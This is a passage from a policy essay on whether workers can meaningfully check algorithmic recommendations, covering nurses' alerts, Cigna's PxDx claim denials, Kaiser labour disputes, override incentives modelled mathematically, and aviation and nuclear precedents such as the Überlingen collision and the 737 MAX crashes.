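Whether nurses can check every alert therefore depends on staffing. Three nurses with this workload need a combined 12 hours of checking time, equivalent to one extra nurse on every shift. A rule that staff must evaluate every alert, such as the one Elven Mitchell described at Kaiser Permanente, does not give them that time. A hospital that will not pay for the extra nurse can try to send fewer alerts, or to shorten each check by putting the relevant data beside the alert.

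Time alone doesn't guarantee a real check, since the physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case and still followed planted errors. But using AI well can take longer than working without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care decisions but needed more time. An employer who buys such software to save labour and then cuts staff may lose the improvement.

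### No access to the reasons or the raw data

Sometimes a reviewer has time to check but sees only a score or a flag. Beebe complained that she couldn't know why her sepsis alert had appeared. A nurse can compare such an alert with her own impression of the patient, but she cannot tell whether the software has found something she missed or has misread a laboratory value. Whether she defers to the alert or guesses, she can miss an error in the data the software used.

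Bainbridge argued that if a company uses a computer because human judgment is not good enough for a decision, a human monitor has no sound basis for judging whether the computer decided correctly. At best, the monitor can notice that a result looks unreasonable. This objection is strongest where software combines hundreds of measurements. It is weaker where workers have their own information, as hotline workers in Allegheny County did when they looked up the original records behind a faulty score.

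Explanations have a poor record as a remedy. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

Checking an AI's sources can also mislead a reviewer. Chanda and colleagues had physicians judge whether an AI's sources supported its answer. When the AI was right and the physicians had been wrong, they corrected their mistake 77 percent of the time if they found support in the sources, compared with 34 percent if they found none. But apparent support also made them more likely to accept wrong answers. Because the AI had chosen the sources, reading them was a weaker test than it appeared.

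A worker who can see the raw data, such as the blood pressure readings or the original report, can disagree with the software's recommendation without relying on the software's explanation for it. The raw data is probably more useful to a reviewer than an explanation, although it takes longer to use.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Reviewers can lack both time and information. A well-documented example comes from health insurance, where a wrong decision more often harms the patient's finances than their health. In March 2023 ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum into one of the largest American insurers. Cigna's PxDx system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, listed the tests and treatments the company accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim did not match the list, the system marked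 it for denial and passed it to a company doctor, because many states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Every month the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases.

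Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each, and would take 5,000 hours at one minute each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about a year of full-time work at a minute each. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the team behind the system, said reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay many small claims.

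Automation bias explains little of this. On this account, the doctors' work gave them no opportunity to disagree with the list, whether or not they trusted it.

Cigna denied coverage of a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician it insured. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The company had estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so it could not have learned from appeals alone how often the system was wrong.

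Cigna disputes the account, calling the reporting "biased and incomplete" and saying it is incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that gives both sides' positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

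The company has a point about simple rules. If a health plan excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who reads the whole file may have nothing to add, and the fast denial may be right. But then the doctor's signature adds no medical judgment, and a patient who sees it on a denial letter could reasonably think it does.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. Cigna had supplied a medical officer's sworn statement to that effect, and the plaintiffs had offered no evidence against it. Courthouse News reports that he also dismissed the claim for wrongly denied benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled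 them to payment.

The judge let the plaintiffs continue with their central complaint that Cigna breached its duty to members by handing medical decisions to its PxDx algorithm. The plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because its doctors controlled PxDx. The judge replied that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plan's plain language (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). He had to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so he made no finding about how long the doctors spent reviewing claims.

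The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another plaintiff on August 12, 2026, leaving two. According to the *Joint Stipulation and (Proposed) Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed October 29, 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to argue that the case should proceed as a class action. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. Lawyers in a similar Connecticut case are sharing the interviews of Cigna's witnesses, whose sworn testimony could settle what the doctors looked at.

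### Loss of skill through disuse

A worker who has relied on software for months may recognise less in a patient or image than she used to. She then misses errors she would once have caught, and may not know that her judgment has changed. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has monitored an automated process for a long time may have become an inexperienced one.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible adenomas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, studied how doctors who had begun to use such a system performed without it. Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* describes an observational study of more than 1,400 colonoscopies by experienced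 doctors.

HMP Global Learning Network reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of unassisted examinations before they began using AI and in 22.4 percent of those afterwards. That would mean they found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. The odds of finding an adenoma were still lower after exposure to AI when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

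The AI may not have caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the tool was introduced, from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with nearly twice the work may find fewer adenomas whatever software they use. The study also measured how well doctors search without AI, not whether they notice the AI's mistakes. A doctor who gets worse at finding adenomas would presumably also get worse at noticing when the AI misses one, but that would need testing.

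New workers raise a harder problem, because they may never acquire the skill. Inexperienced radiologists were the easiest to mislead in both the mammogram and aneurysm studies. People gain experience from routine cases, which are the ones employers most readily give to software. A hospital could therefore have good reviewers for years, then lose them as the staff who learned the work without AI retire.

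### Alert fatigue

Reviewers can also reject recommendations without checking them. Prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and high doses. A doctor may see the same interaction warning every time she renews a prescription for a patient who has taken both drugs safely for years. After dismissing hundreds of such warnings, she may close the next one without reading it and miss a combination that could kill the patient. This habit is known as alert fatigue. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of the early research, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-safety alerts.

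Many of these overrides are correct, which makes the habit hard to break. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 alerts call for a change to the prescription. A doctor who dismisses all 1,000 unread is right 950 times, far more often than one who obeys every alert. More than half of her overrides are right, so she passes the simple break-even test. But she fails the weighted test if ignoring a true warning does 100 times as much harm as obeying a false one. To pass, she would have to override false alerts at more than five times the rate of true ones, and she overrides both at the same rate.

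Alert fatigue and automation bias both save workers the few minutes it takes to check an alert. A nurse who has time to check only 10 of her 40 alerts must handle the other 30 without checking them. If the software is usually right, she will probably follow it, and if it is usually wrong, she will probably dismiss it. She could do both in one shift, following a sepsis alert that carries a compulsory protocol and dismissing a drug warning that closes with a click.

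### Why an override rate does not prove that anyone checked

Employers can easily record how often workers override algorithmic recommendations. A low override rate does not show that workers are rubber-stamping or that the software is good, and a higher rate does not show that workers are exercising independent judgment.

If software makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, a careful nurse might catch 30 of the errors and wrongly override 20 correct recommendations, making 50 overrides in all. A nurse who never reads the recommendations and rejects one in 20 at random also makes 50 overrides, but catches only two or three errors. Their employer would record a 5 percent override rate for both. A third nurse might override nothing all week because she is afraid of discipline, or because she checked everything and the software made no mistakes.

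A high dismissal rate is just as ambiguous. If 50 of 1,000 drug alerts matter, a doctor who reads them all and judges perfectly dismisses 950, or 95 percent. A doctor who dismisses 950 at random has the same rate but ignores, on average, 47 or 48 of the 50 alerts that matter.

A reviewer who checks well overrides wrong recommendations much more often than correct ones, while a reviewer who does not check overrides both at the same rate. An employer can tell the two apart only by knowing which recommendations were wrong. Ordinary records seldom show this. For example, a patient may recover after an unnecessary treatment without anyone learning that it was not needed. An employer can find out by having experts re-examine a sample of cases, or by planting known errors among the real recommendations.

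## What it costs a worker to override

A nurse can check a recommendation properly, conclude that it is probably wrong, and still follow it because she could lose more by overriding it. How sure she needs to be before overriding depends on how much she would lose by rejecting a correct recommendation and how much she would lose by following a wrong one.

### How sure a worker has to be

Let p be the worker's estimate of the chance that the software is wrong. Let r be what it costs her personally to override a recommendation that was right, for example through discipline or a lawsuit, and let b be what it costs her to follow one that was wrong. Overriding then has an expected cost of (1 − p)r, and following has an expected cost of pb. A worker who thinks only of protecting herself overrides when following would cost her more, which happens when:

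p > r/(r + b)

If a worker's penalty for a mistaken override is four times her penalty for a mistaken approval, she overrides only when she is more than 80 percent sure that the software is wrong. At 70 percent she follows it, although she thinks it is probably wrong. The penalty for a mistaken override will often be larger, because a worker who followed the protocol can share the blame with the hospital that wrote it, while one who departed from it made the decision alone.

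The threshold can be very different for the patient. Suppose the software rates a patient as low-risk and recommends no test for sepsis, but the nurse suspects an infection. If she overrides the software and it was right, the patient has a needless test, which we can count as a harm of 1. If she follows it and it was wrong, the patient has untreated sepsis, a harm of 9. With these harms in place of the nurse's, the formula gives 1/(1 + 9), so the patient is better off with the test whenever the chance of an error is above 10 percent. When the chance is between 10 and 80 percent, following the software is safer for the nurse but worse for the patient.

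The patient's threshold is much higher when the software raises an alert and the nurse doubts it, as Melissa Beebe did at UC Davis. Overriding a correct alert means missing a case of sepsis, so the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent. A nurse who overrides at 80 percent would skip the test slightly too readily. A hospital therefore gives nurses roughly the right incentive if it penalises them more for ignoring a true sepsis alert than for drawing blood after a false one. But applying the same penalties to low-risk scores discourages nurses from asking for tests that patients need.

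Few nurses think only of themselves. A nurse whose own costs are 4 for wrongly overriding the low-risk score and 1 for wrongly following it faces total costs of 5 and 10 if she gives the patient's harms equal weight. Her threshold then falls to 33 percent, still more than three times the patient's. The model also assumes her estimate of p is accurate, but an overconfident nurse's estimate can exceed any threshold even when she is wrong to override.

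### Protection from penalties and fear of blame

Protection from retaliation lowers r. Suppose that 3 of the nurse's 4 units of cost come from her employer's penalties, and the other comes from embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit. If a law or union contract removes the penalties, r falls from 4 to 1 and her threshold drops from 80 to 50 percent.

This moves her closer to the patient's 10 percent threshold for the low-risk score but further from the 90 percent threshold for the sepsis alert. A nurse who is 60 percent sure that an alert is false would now skip the blood test. Skipping it has an expected harm to the patient of 3.6, compared with 0.6 for drawing the blood. California's hospitals feared that a ban on retaliation would protect this kind of override.

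Employers, courts or legislators could instead increase the penalty for following a bad recommendation, which would raise b. With r at 1 and b at 9, the nurse's threshold for the low-risk score would match the patient's. If b rose to 19, she would override whenever she saw more than a 5 percent chance of an error. Suppose she has 100 patients whose low-risk scores each have a 6 percent chance of being wrong. She would have all 100 tested, and about 94 of the tests would be needless, a total harm of 94. Following the scores would miss about 6 cases of sepsis, a total harm of 54. A worker makes these defensive overrides to avoid blame, not because she expects them to help the patient.

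In a 2026 survey by the Massachusetts Nurses Association, a union, 81 percent of respondents worried about being held legally responsible if AI advice harmed a patient (Hoodline, 2026). Eight in ten had received no training on AI. The survey does not show how this worry affects nurses' decisions. Some may override more often, but a nurse who expects blame whatever she decides may follow the protocol because it is quicker.

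### Approval, paperwork and performance scores

Overriding also burdens a worker, even when she is right. She may have to find a supervisor or fill in a form, and she may fall behind on her other work. If c is the sum of these burdens, her threshold becomes (r + c)/(r + b). The table shows this threshold when b is 1.

| | No extra cost (c = 0) | Some extra cost (c = 0.5) | High extra cost (c = 1) |
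|---|---|---|---|
| With the employer's penalties (r = 4) | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Without the employer's penalties (r = 1) | 50% | 75% | 100% |

In the last column, the worker never overrides, even when she is certain the software is wrong, and removing the penalties doesn't change this. A hospital could keep a promise never to punish overrides and still see almost no overrides if each one required a long search for a doctor.

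Supervisor approval is probably the largest of these burdens on a busy ward, though a second opinion can stop a mistaken override. But if a hospital requires a nurse to get a doctor's agreement only when she wants to ignore an alert, the doctor never reviews the wrong recommendations she follows.

Overriding a recommendation takes a nurse more work than following it when following takes one click and overriding requires a written reason. The hospital needs those reasons to find out where its software fails, and the nurse may later need them to defend herself. But a nurse who cannot yet put her doubt into words may find it easier to follow the recommendation.

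Employers can also record how often a worker overrides recommendations. If managers use these records in appraisals, even correct overrides count against the worker, because the records seldom show which ones were correct.

Such appraisals can also punish workers for having difficult cases. Suppose two equally skilled nurses, one in oncology and one in maternity, each override 60 percent of the software's wrong recommendations and 2 percent of its correct ones. If the software is wrong 20 percent of the time in oncology and 4 percent in maternity, the oncology nurse overrides 13.6 percent of its recommendations and the maternity nurse 4.3 percent. A manager who compared the two rates might ask the oncology nurse to explain herself, although her patients need overrides more often.

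An employer can discourage overrides without counting them. Checking a recommendation takes time, so a productivity score that rewards speed penalises a worker who stops to question the software.

### Kaiser's advice nurses

The most detailed recent account of such scores concerns Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital operator that is California's largest private employer. Its advice nurses answer patients' calls and judge how urgently they need care. *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), an investigation which CalMatters and The Markup published in July, draws on interviews with seven current and former nurses. The nurses said that calls longer than 15 minutes routinely drew criticism from managers or led to a performance meeting, and that call time counted towards their monthly scores.

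They also said they had to keep to a script and give no more than two or three pieces of advice. When the lines were busy, they had 30 seconds or less between calls, compared with about 10 minutes in earlier years. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, described staying on the phone for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police reached him. She knew during the call that it would throw off her average for weeks.

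Her worry is plausible. If a nurse's other calls last 14 minutes each, she needs 45 of them, or more than ten hours on the phone, to offset a single 60-minute call and average 15 minutes.

Kaiser denies this. A spokesperson said the company does not use average handle time, the usual call-centre measure of speed, to assess performance or "enforce call time metrics". He said its tools support quality assurance and are subject to human review. The company would not share details of its internal technology, so outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement.

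The investigation's evidence concerns monitoring and pace, and includes no record of Kaiser punishing a nurse for an override. The closest evidence comes from Pa Vue, a call-centre nurse who has represented colleagues at performance meetings. She said she had seen nurses receive lower scores for going against software recommendations based on their professional opinion. Her account is first-hand, but she is a union representative in a labour dispute, and the investigation includes no score sheets or figures to support it. Sanchez said she had not seen Kaiser dismiss anyone over long calls, but she feared the pressure would lead nurses to quit or retire early.

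The effect on patients is also unclear. The nurses lose contact with callers after each call, so they could not tell whether the time pressure had hurt anyone. CalMatters asked the state's health-plan regulator for records in 2024 and found no patient complaints against Kaiser about call times.

But pressure to keep calls short can still discourage nurses from overriding the software. A nurse who doubts its recommendation has to ask the caller more questions, and Vue said she once lost points for repeating advice to a patient with unusual symptoms and possible heart trouble. If managers criticise long calls, a nurse who acts on her doubts can be criticised even if they turn out to be justified.

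From summer 2024 until that November, Kaiser also tested AI that rated the empathy and tone of nurses' voices. Nurses circulated a petition against it, and one told The Markup that it graded them wrongly "all the time". After the test ended, managers told union representatives that they might bring the program back.

### Scores that nurses cannot change

Sometimes the software gives nurses no way to record their disagreement. In the larger National Nurses United survey, which ran from January 18 to March 4, 2024, this complaint came from 29 percent of nurses whose facilities use one kind of software and 40 percent of those whose facilities use another. The survey had 2,300 respondents, but the union did not give the size of either group when it announced the figures.

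A nurse who cannot edit a patient's risk score may still be able to act against it, for example by visiting the patient more often than a low score suggests. But the score stays in the record, where the next shift may rely on it, and the hospital may use it to decide how many nurses the ward needs.

Half of the respondents said their employers used algorithms to estimate how ill patients were and how many hours of nursing they would need. Of those nurses, 69 percent (roughly 800 people, if everyone answered the question) said the estimates did not match their own assessments. Cathy Kennedy, a vice president of the union at the time, described a "vicious cycle" in which software underestimates how ill the patients are and the hospital assigns too few nurses. The nurses then fall behind on the records that the software uses for its next estimate. If she is right, being unable to correct one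 estimate also leaves nurses less time to question the next.

The survey cannot show how common these problems are among American nurses. The union announced the results without a response rate or an explanation of how it recruited respondents. Nurses who had bad experiences with the software were probably more likely to answer. A mismatch also does not prove that the nurse was right, since nobody compared the two assessments with what happened to the patient.

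### What unions have won and sought

Unions have negotiated limits on employers' use of AI, but so far the contract clauses do more to protect jobs and consultation than the right to override.

Kaiser's therapists in Southern California won one such clause, under which new technology, including AI, "is not to replace but to assist" employees in providing care. Their union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), quotes the clause in a fact sheet (2026). The contract runs from October 2024 to September 2028. Members approved it in May 2025 after a strike, as NUHW's *Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Vote to Ratify Four-Year Contract* (2025) reports.

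Jess Metzinger, a Kaiser therapist in Northern California, described the clause as limiting AI to documentation and other background tasks. The quoted wording is less restrictive, because software that recommends a treatment could also count as assisting a therapist. The clause does not specify what happens if the therapist rejects the recommendation.

Other parts of the same contract may affect overrides more. NUHW's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2026) sets aside hours for work such as contacting patients, and managers may not book appointments into most of them. It also has a grievance procedure that can lead to arbitration, and a notice printed with it reminds members that they can have a union representative present when an employer's questions could lead to discipline. These provisions don't mention AI, but they can make overriding easier by giving a therapist some time to check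 and a way to contest a penalty. However, the contract also lets Kaiser change its "clinical models of care" at its sole discretion. Kaiser must meet a group of employees once a year to hear their views on the model, but it does not have to follow them.

About 2,400 Kaiser therapists in Northern California want the "assist" clause too. They struck for one day in March 2026, and about 23,000 Kaiser nurses stopped work in sympathy. Metzinger told KTVU that Kaiser had repeatedly refused the wording because it wanted "flexibility" (*Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*). Kaiser accused the union of spreading a "false narrative". It said that AI does not make care decisions and that Kaiser had never cut mental health clinicians' jobs in the region through a reduction in force.

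The therapists also say Kaiser now uses less qualified call-centre workers and an online questionnaire, instead of licensed clinicians, to screen new patients. In a complaint to the state regulator, which is investigating, the union alleges that the questionnaire instantly recommends care, with no sign that a clinician has read the answers. KPBS's *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026) reports that Kaiser denies using AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions. The company said in a 2025 blog post that a health professional reviews the answers. If the union is right, an override clause would not help these patients, because no therapist is there to use it when the software makes its recommendation.

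The therapists' union rejected Kaiser's proposal on AI, and in June 2026 Kaiser Permanente (2026) announced that the talks would go to mediation. According to the union's fact sheet, Kaiser offered an AI committee but could ignore its recommendations and veto its union members. The union is also resisting Kaiser's demand for sole discretion over models of care, although the union's Southern California contract already contains similar wording. KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI* (2026) reported that the two sides still had no deal by early September, after more than a year.

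The California Nurses Association began separate talks with Kaiser in July 2026 on behalf of about 25,000 nurses, and its members picketed 22 Kaiser sites on September 1. KALW's *Kaiser nurses picket over staffing and AI* reports that they wanted more staff and a say in how Kaiser uses AI. Kaiser replied that it meets or exceeds the state's staffing rules. The nurses also had no settlement in early September.

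The staffing demand may affect overrides as much as any wording on AI, since nurses with fewer patients have more time to check recommendations. The nurses' contract already requires Kaiser to notify the union about new technology. The union told The Markup that these notices do not always arrive, but that it had stopped a pilot programme in which cameras would have replaced the nurses who sit with confused patients.

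The Alliance of Health Care Unions, a different group of Kaiser unions that includes nurses, agreed with Kaiser in August 2025 on an AI article that comes closer to a right to override. The text, in UNAC/UHCP's *AI and Technology* (2025), commits the parties to AI that complements clinical judgment, with "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) calls the agreement the first comprehensive effort by a major healthcare employer and its unions to give workers a voice in every phase of AI's use.

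A nurse could cite that sentence to defend an override, but the words "as appropriate" allow a manager to argue that her intervention was inappropriate. The article does not guarantee that she will escape discipline. It requires Kaiser to inform the union about new AI that monitors productivity or performance, but does not prohibit managers from using override data in appraisals. An advisory taskforce of five union and five management members may discuss performance evaluation and discipline.

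Doctors at Allina Health may get more direct protection. In 2026, after a four-day strike, 150 of them reached a tentative agreement on their first union contract, though members had yet to vote on it. Their union told CBS News (*Tentative agreement reached for Allina Health doctors after four-day strike*) that the contract includes greater professional autonomy and a grievance process to protect doctors who advocate for patients. A doctor whose employer punished her for overriding software could plausibly use that process regardless of what the contract said about AI, because she would only have to show that she acted for her patient.

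## Long-standing rights to depart from instructions in aviation, nuclear power and transport

Kaiser's agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions provides for human intervention "as appropriate" but does not specify who decides what is appropriate. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power settled that question decades ago with rules that specify who may depart from an instruction and when. Many of these instructions come from people or rulebooks rather than software, but the worker faces a similar choice between following them and trusting her own judgment.

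### The pilot's final authority

In the United States, the pilot in command is directly responsible for how the aircraft is flown and has "final authority" over it under *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (Code of Federal Regulations, 14 CFR 91.3). In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as necessary to deal with it, but must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report afterwards if it asks for one.

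A pilot in an emergency can depart from an air traffic controller's clearance without asking permission first. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a chapter of its manual for pilots, requires her to notify the controller as soon as possible and get an amended clearance. Because she can do this after acting, explaining her decision takes little time away from handling the emergency. Melissa Beebe, by contrast, says she needed a doctor's approval before she could set aside a sepsis alert.

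The rule does not mention penalties from an airline, so a pilot who fears them must rely on another law or her union contract for protection. The AIM's *Emergency Procedures* (2023), a later edition of the same chapter, notes that if the pilot can no longer fly, an emergency landing system may also take over the aircraft and deviate as the emergency requires.

Pilots must normally follow a controller's clearance. The US regulation *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* (14 CFR 91.123) allows a pilot to depart from it in an emergency or in response to an advisory from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. The pilot must then tell the controller as soon as possible. The FAA had allowed pilots to follow these advisories since it first tested the system, and it added the policy to the regulation through *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances*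 (1995).

This rule permits but does not require a pilot to follow the advisory instead of the controller. After a collision over Germany in 2002, investigators concluded that pilots should be required to follow such advisories.

### The Überlingen collision

The collision-avoidance system TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point. Above 20,000 feet, it announces "traffic, traffic" when that point is less than 48 seconds away and, at 35 seconds, advises the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a history of the accident, the designers expected pilots to respond without consulting a controller and to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds.

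On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was handling both while guiding a late arrival at another airport from a second workstation. His colleague was resting, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning and his main telephone line, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him.

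Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from recordings. The table follows the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins an order to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | TCAS advises a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS advises a descent, and the captain follows it |
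| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

In the BFU's opinion, an instructor was in charge of the Tupolev. He ordered the descent while the controller was still speaking. When TCAS advised a climb, a copilot objected, "It says climb." The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, mentioned the advisory again in the last seconds, but nobody acted on it. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

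The Tupolev's crew overrode a correct recommendation from the software when they followed the controller. The BFU found it understandable that the instructor thought his decision was right. The controller had spoken urgently, repeated his order and mentioned the other aircraft. One passage in the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but another described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and TCAS as a help when the crew had no contact with a controller. The pilots had taken a TCAS course but had never practised responding to its advisories in a simulator.

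Over Überlingen, the software had information that the people lacked, the reverse of the successful overrides described earlier. The controller did not know that TCAS had advised the Boeing to descend, and his radar screen could not have shown the descent until 20 seconds before the collision. The BFU thought it unlikely that he could have worked out a safe instruction at that point. The instructor may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite advice.

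The advice also depends on both crews following it, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. If only one crew follows it, both aircraft may descend together, as they did that night. The Tupolev's descent made the Boeing captain's correct response dangerous, whereas a nurse who overrides a sepsis alert leaves her colleagues' alerts as reliable as before.

In October 2002 the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, to require pilots to follow TCAS advisories even when a controller tells them otherwise. In 2004 the BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on a private website for pilots, reports that ICAO now agrees that an advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. The BFU also wanted aircraft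 to send their advisories to controllers automatically, so that controllers would know when their instructions conflicted with one.

The software has priority only in this situation. When TCAS has only announced traffic, pilots should look for the other aircraft and wait, because the display is not precise enough to guide a manoeuvre. Even after an advisory to climb or descend, the BFU's recommendations let a pilot refuse if following it would endanger the aircraft. But a crew with half a minute has little chance of identifying a wrong advisory, and overriding a correct one just once can kill everyone aboard. By the break-even formula, the expected harm from a general freedom to override therefore far exceeds the expected benefit.

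### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots needed to stop MCAS, a software function Boeing had added that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabilizer, a surface on the tail. MCAS acted by itself, rather than making a recommendation to the pilots, when they were flying manually with the flaps up and a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

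Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop it from acting again, they had to use two cutout switches. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes what three crews did.

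The first crew was on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia when a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down several times before the pilots noticed what was happening. The captain used the cutout switches, then turned the system back on. The problem returned almost immediately, so he cut it off again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

On October 29, 2018, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. Over about six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. These pilots kept correcting the movements with the switches on the control wheel, but did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

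Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the problem and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed those switches after the stabilizer had moved automatically twice, and flight data suggest that they used them. But the switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric control of the stabilizer. The stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. The data suggest that the switches were on again about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people aboard died.

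Boeing had assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would recognise an unintended movement and respond immediately. Partly on that basis, it classified the hazard as "major", the second-lowest of four levels. The Ethiopian captain began to counter the first movement about 12 seconds after it started. He was also dealing with a control column shaking to warn of a stall, and speed and altitude readings that differed between the two sides of the cockpit.

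Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also set off other, distracting warnings. The airline crews therefore had to recognise several problems at once, rather than the single one the test pilots faced. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said neither crew had responded as the manufacturer and the regulator expected, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019).

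The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond immediately to a failure should consider every alert that could accompany it. It also wanted aircraft to show pilots more clearly which action to take first, and compared the lack of clear priorities to the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

A rule that always gave software priority would have helped in the Überlingen collision, where the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) was working, but not in the 737 MAX crashes, where the flight-control software (MCAS) was acting on a false sensor reading. The MAX pilots already had the authority to switch MCAS off. They needed to recognise the fault sooner, and the Ethiopian crew also needed a cutout switch that disabled MCAS without disabling their own electric trim control. A hospital that relies on nurses to catch bad recommendations is making an assumption similar to Boeing's,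 that people will notice a fault in time. It could test that assumption on a busy ward with the usual interruptions.

### The nuclear emergency rule

The conditions and technical specifications in a nuclear plant's licence limit how the company may run the reactor. In an emergency, obeying one of them could endanger the public, so a 1983 federal rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows the company to depart from them without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

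The company may depart from the rules only if it must act immediately to protect public health and safety, and no action within the rules would obviously give equal or adequate protection. A companion paragraph, 50.54(y), requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator. *Facility licensee requirements*, part of a newer set of reactor rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats this test and specifies that the approval must come before the action.

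The power does not cover departures that would only save the company money or trouble. If obeying a technical specification would force a shutdown with no benefit to safety, the company can ask the NRC not to enforce the specification. In an emergency, the company can depart from a specification without asking first, but another rule, 10 CFR 50.72, requires it to notify the NRC within an hour.

The right is also less personal than a pilot's, because it belongs to the company. If more senior managers are available, the decision passes to them, according to the NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a proposed notice to plant owners. Those managers do not need an operator's licence or the senior operator's agreement. An industry template for security plans had required the highest-ranking official to get a senior operator's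 approval, but the NRC considered this safeguard optional.

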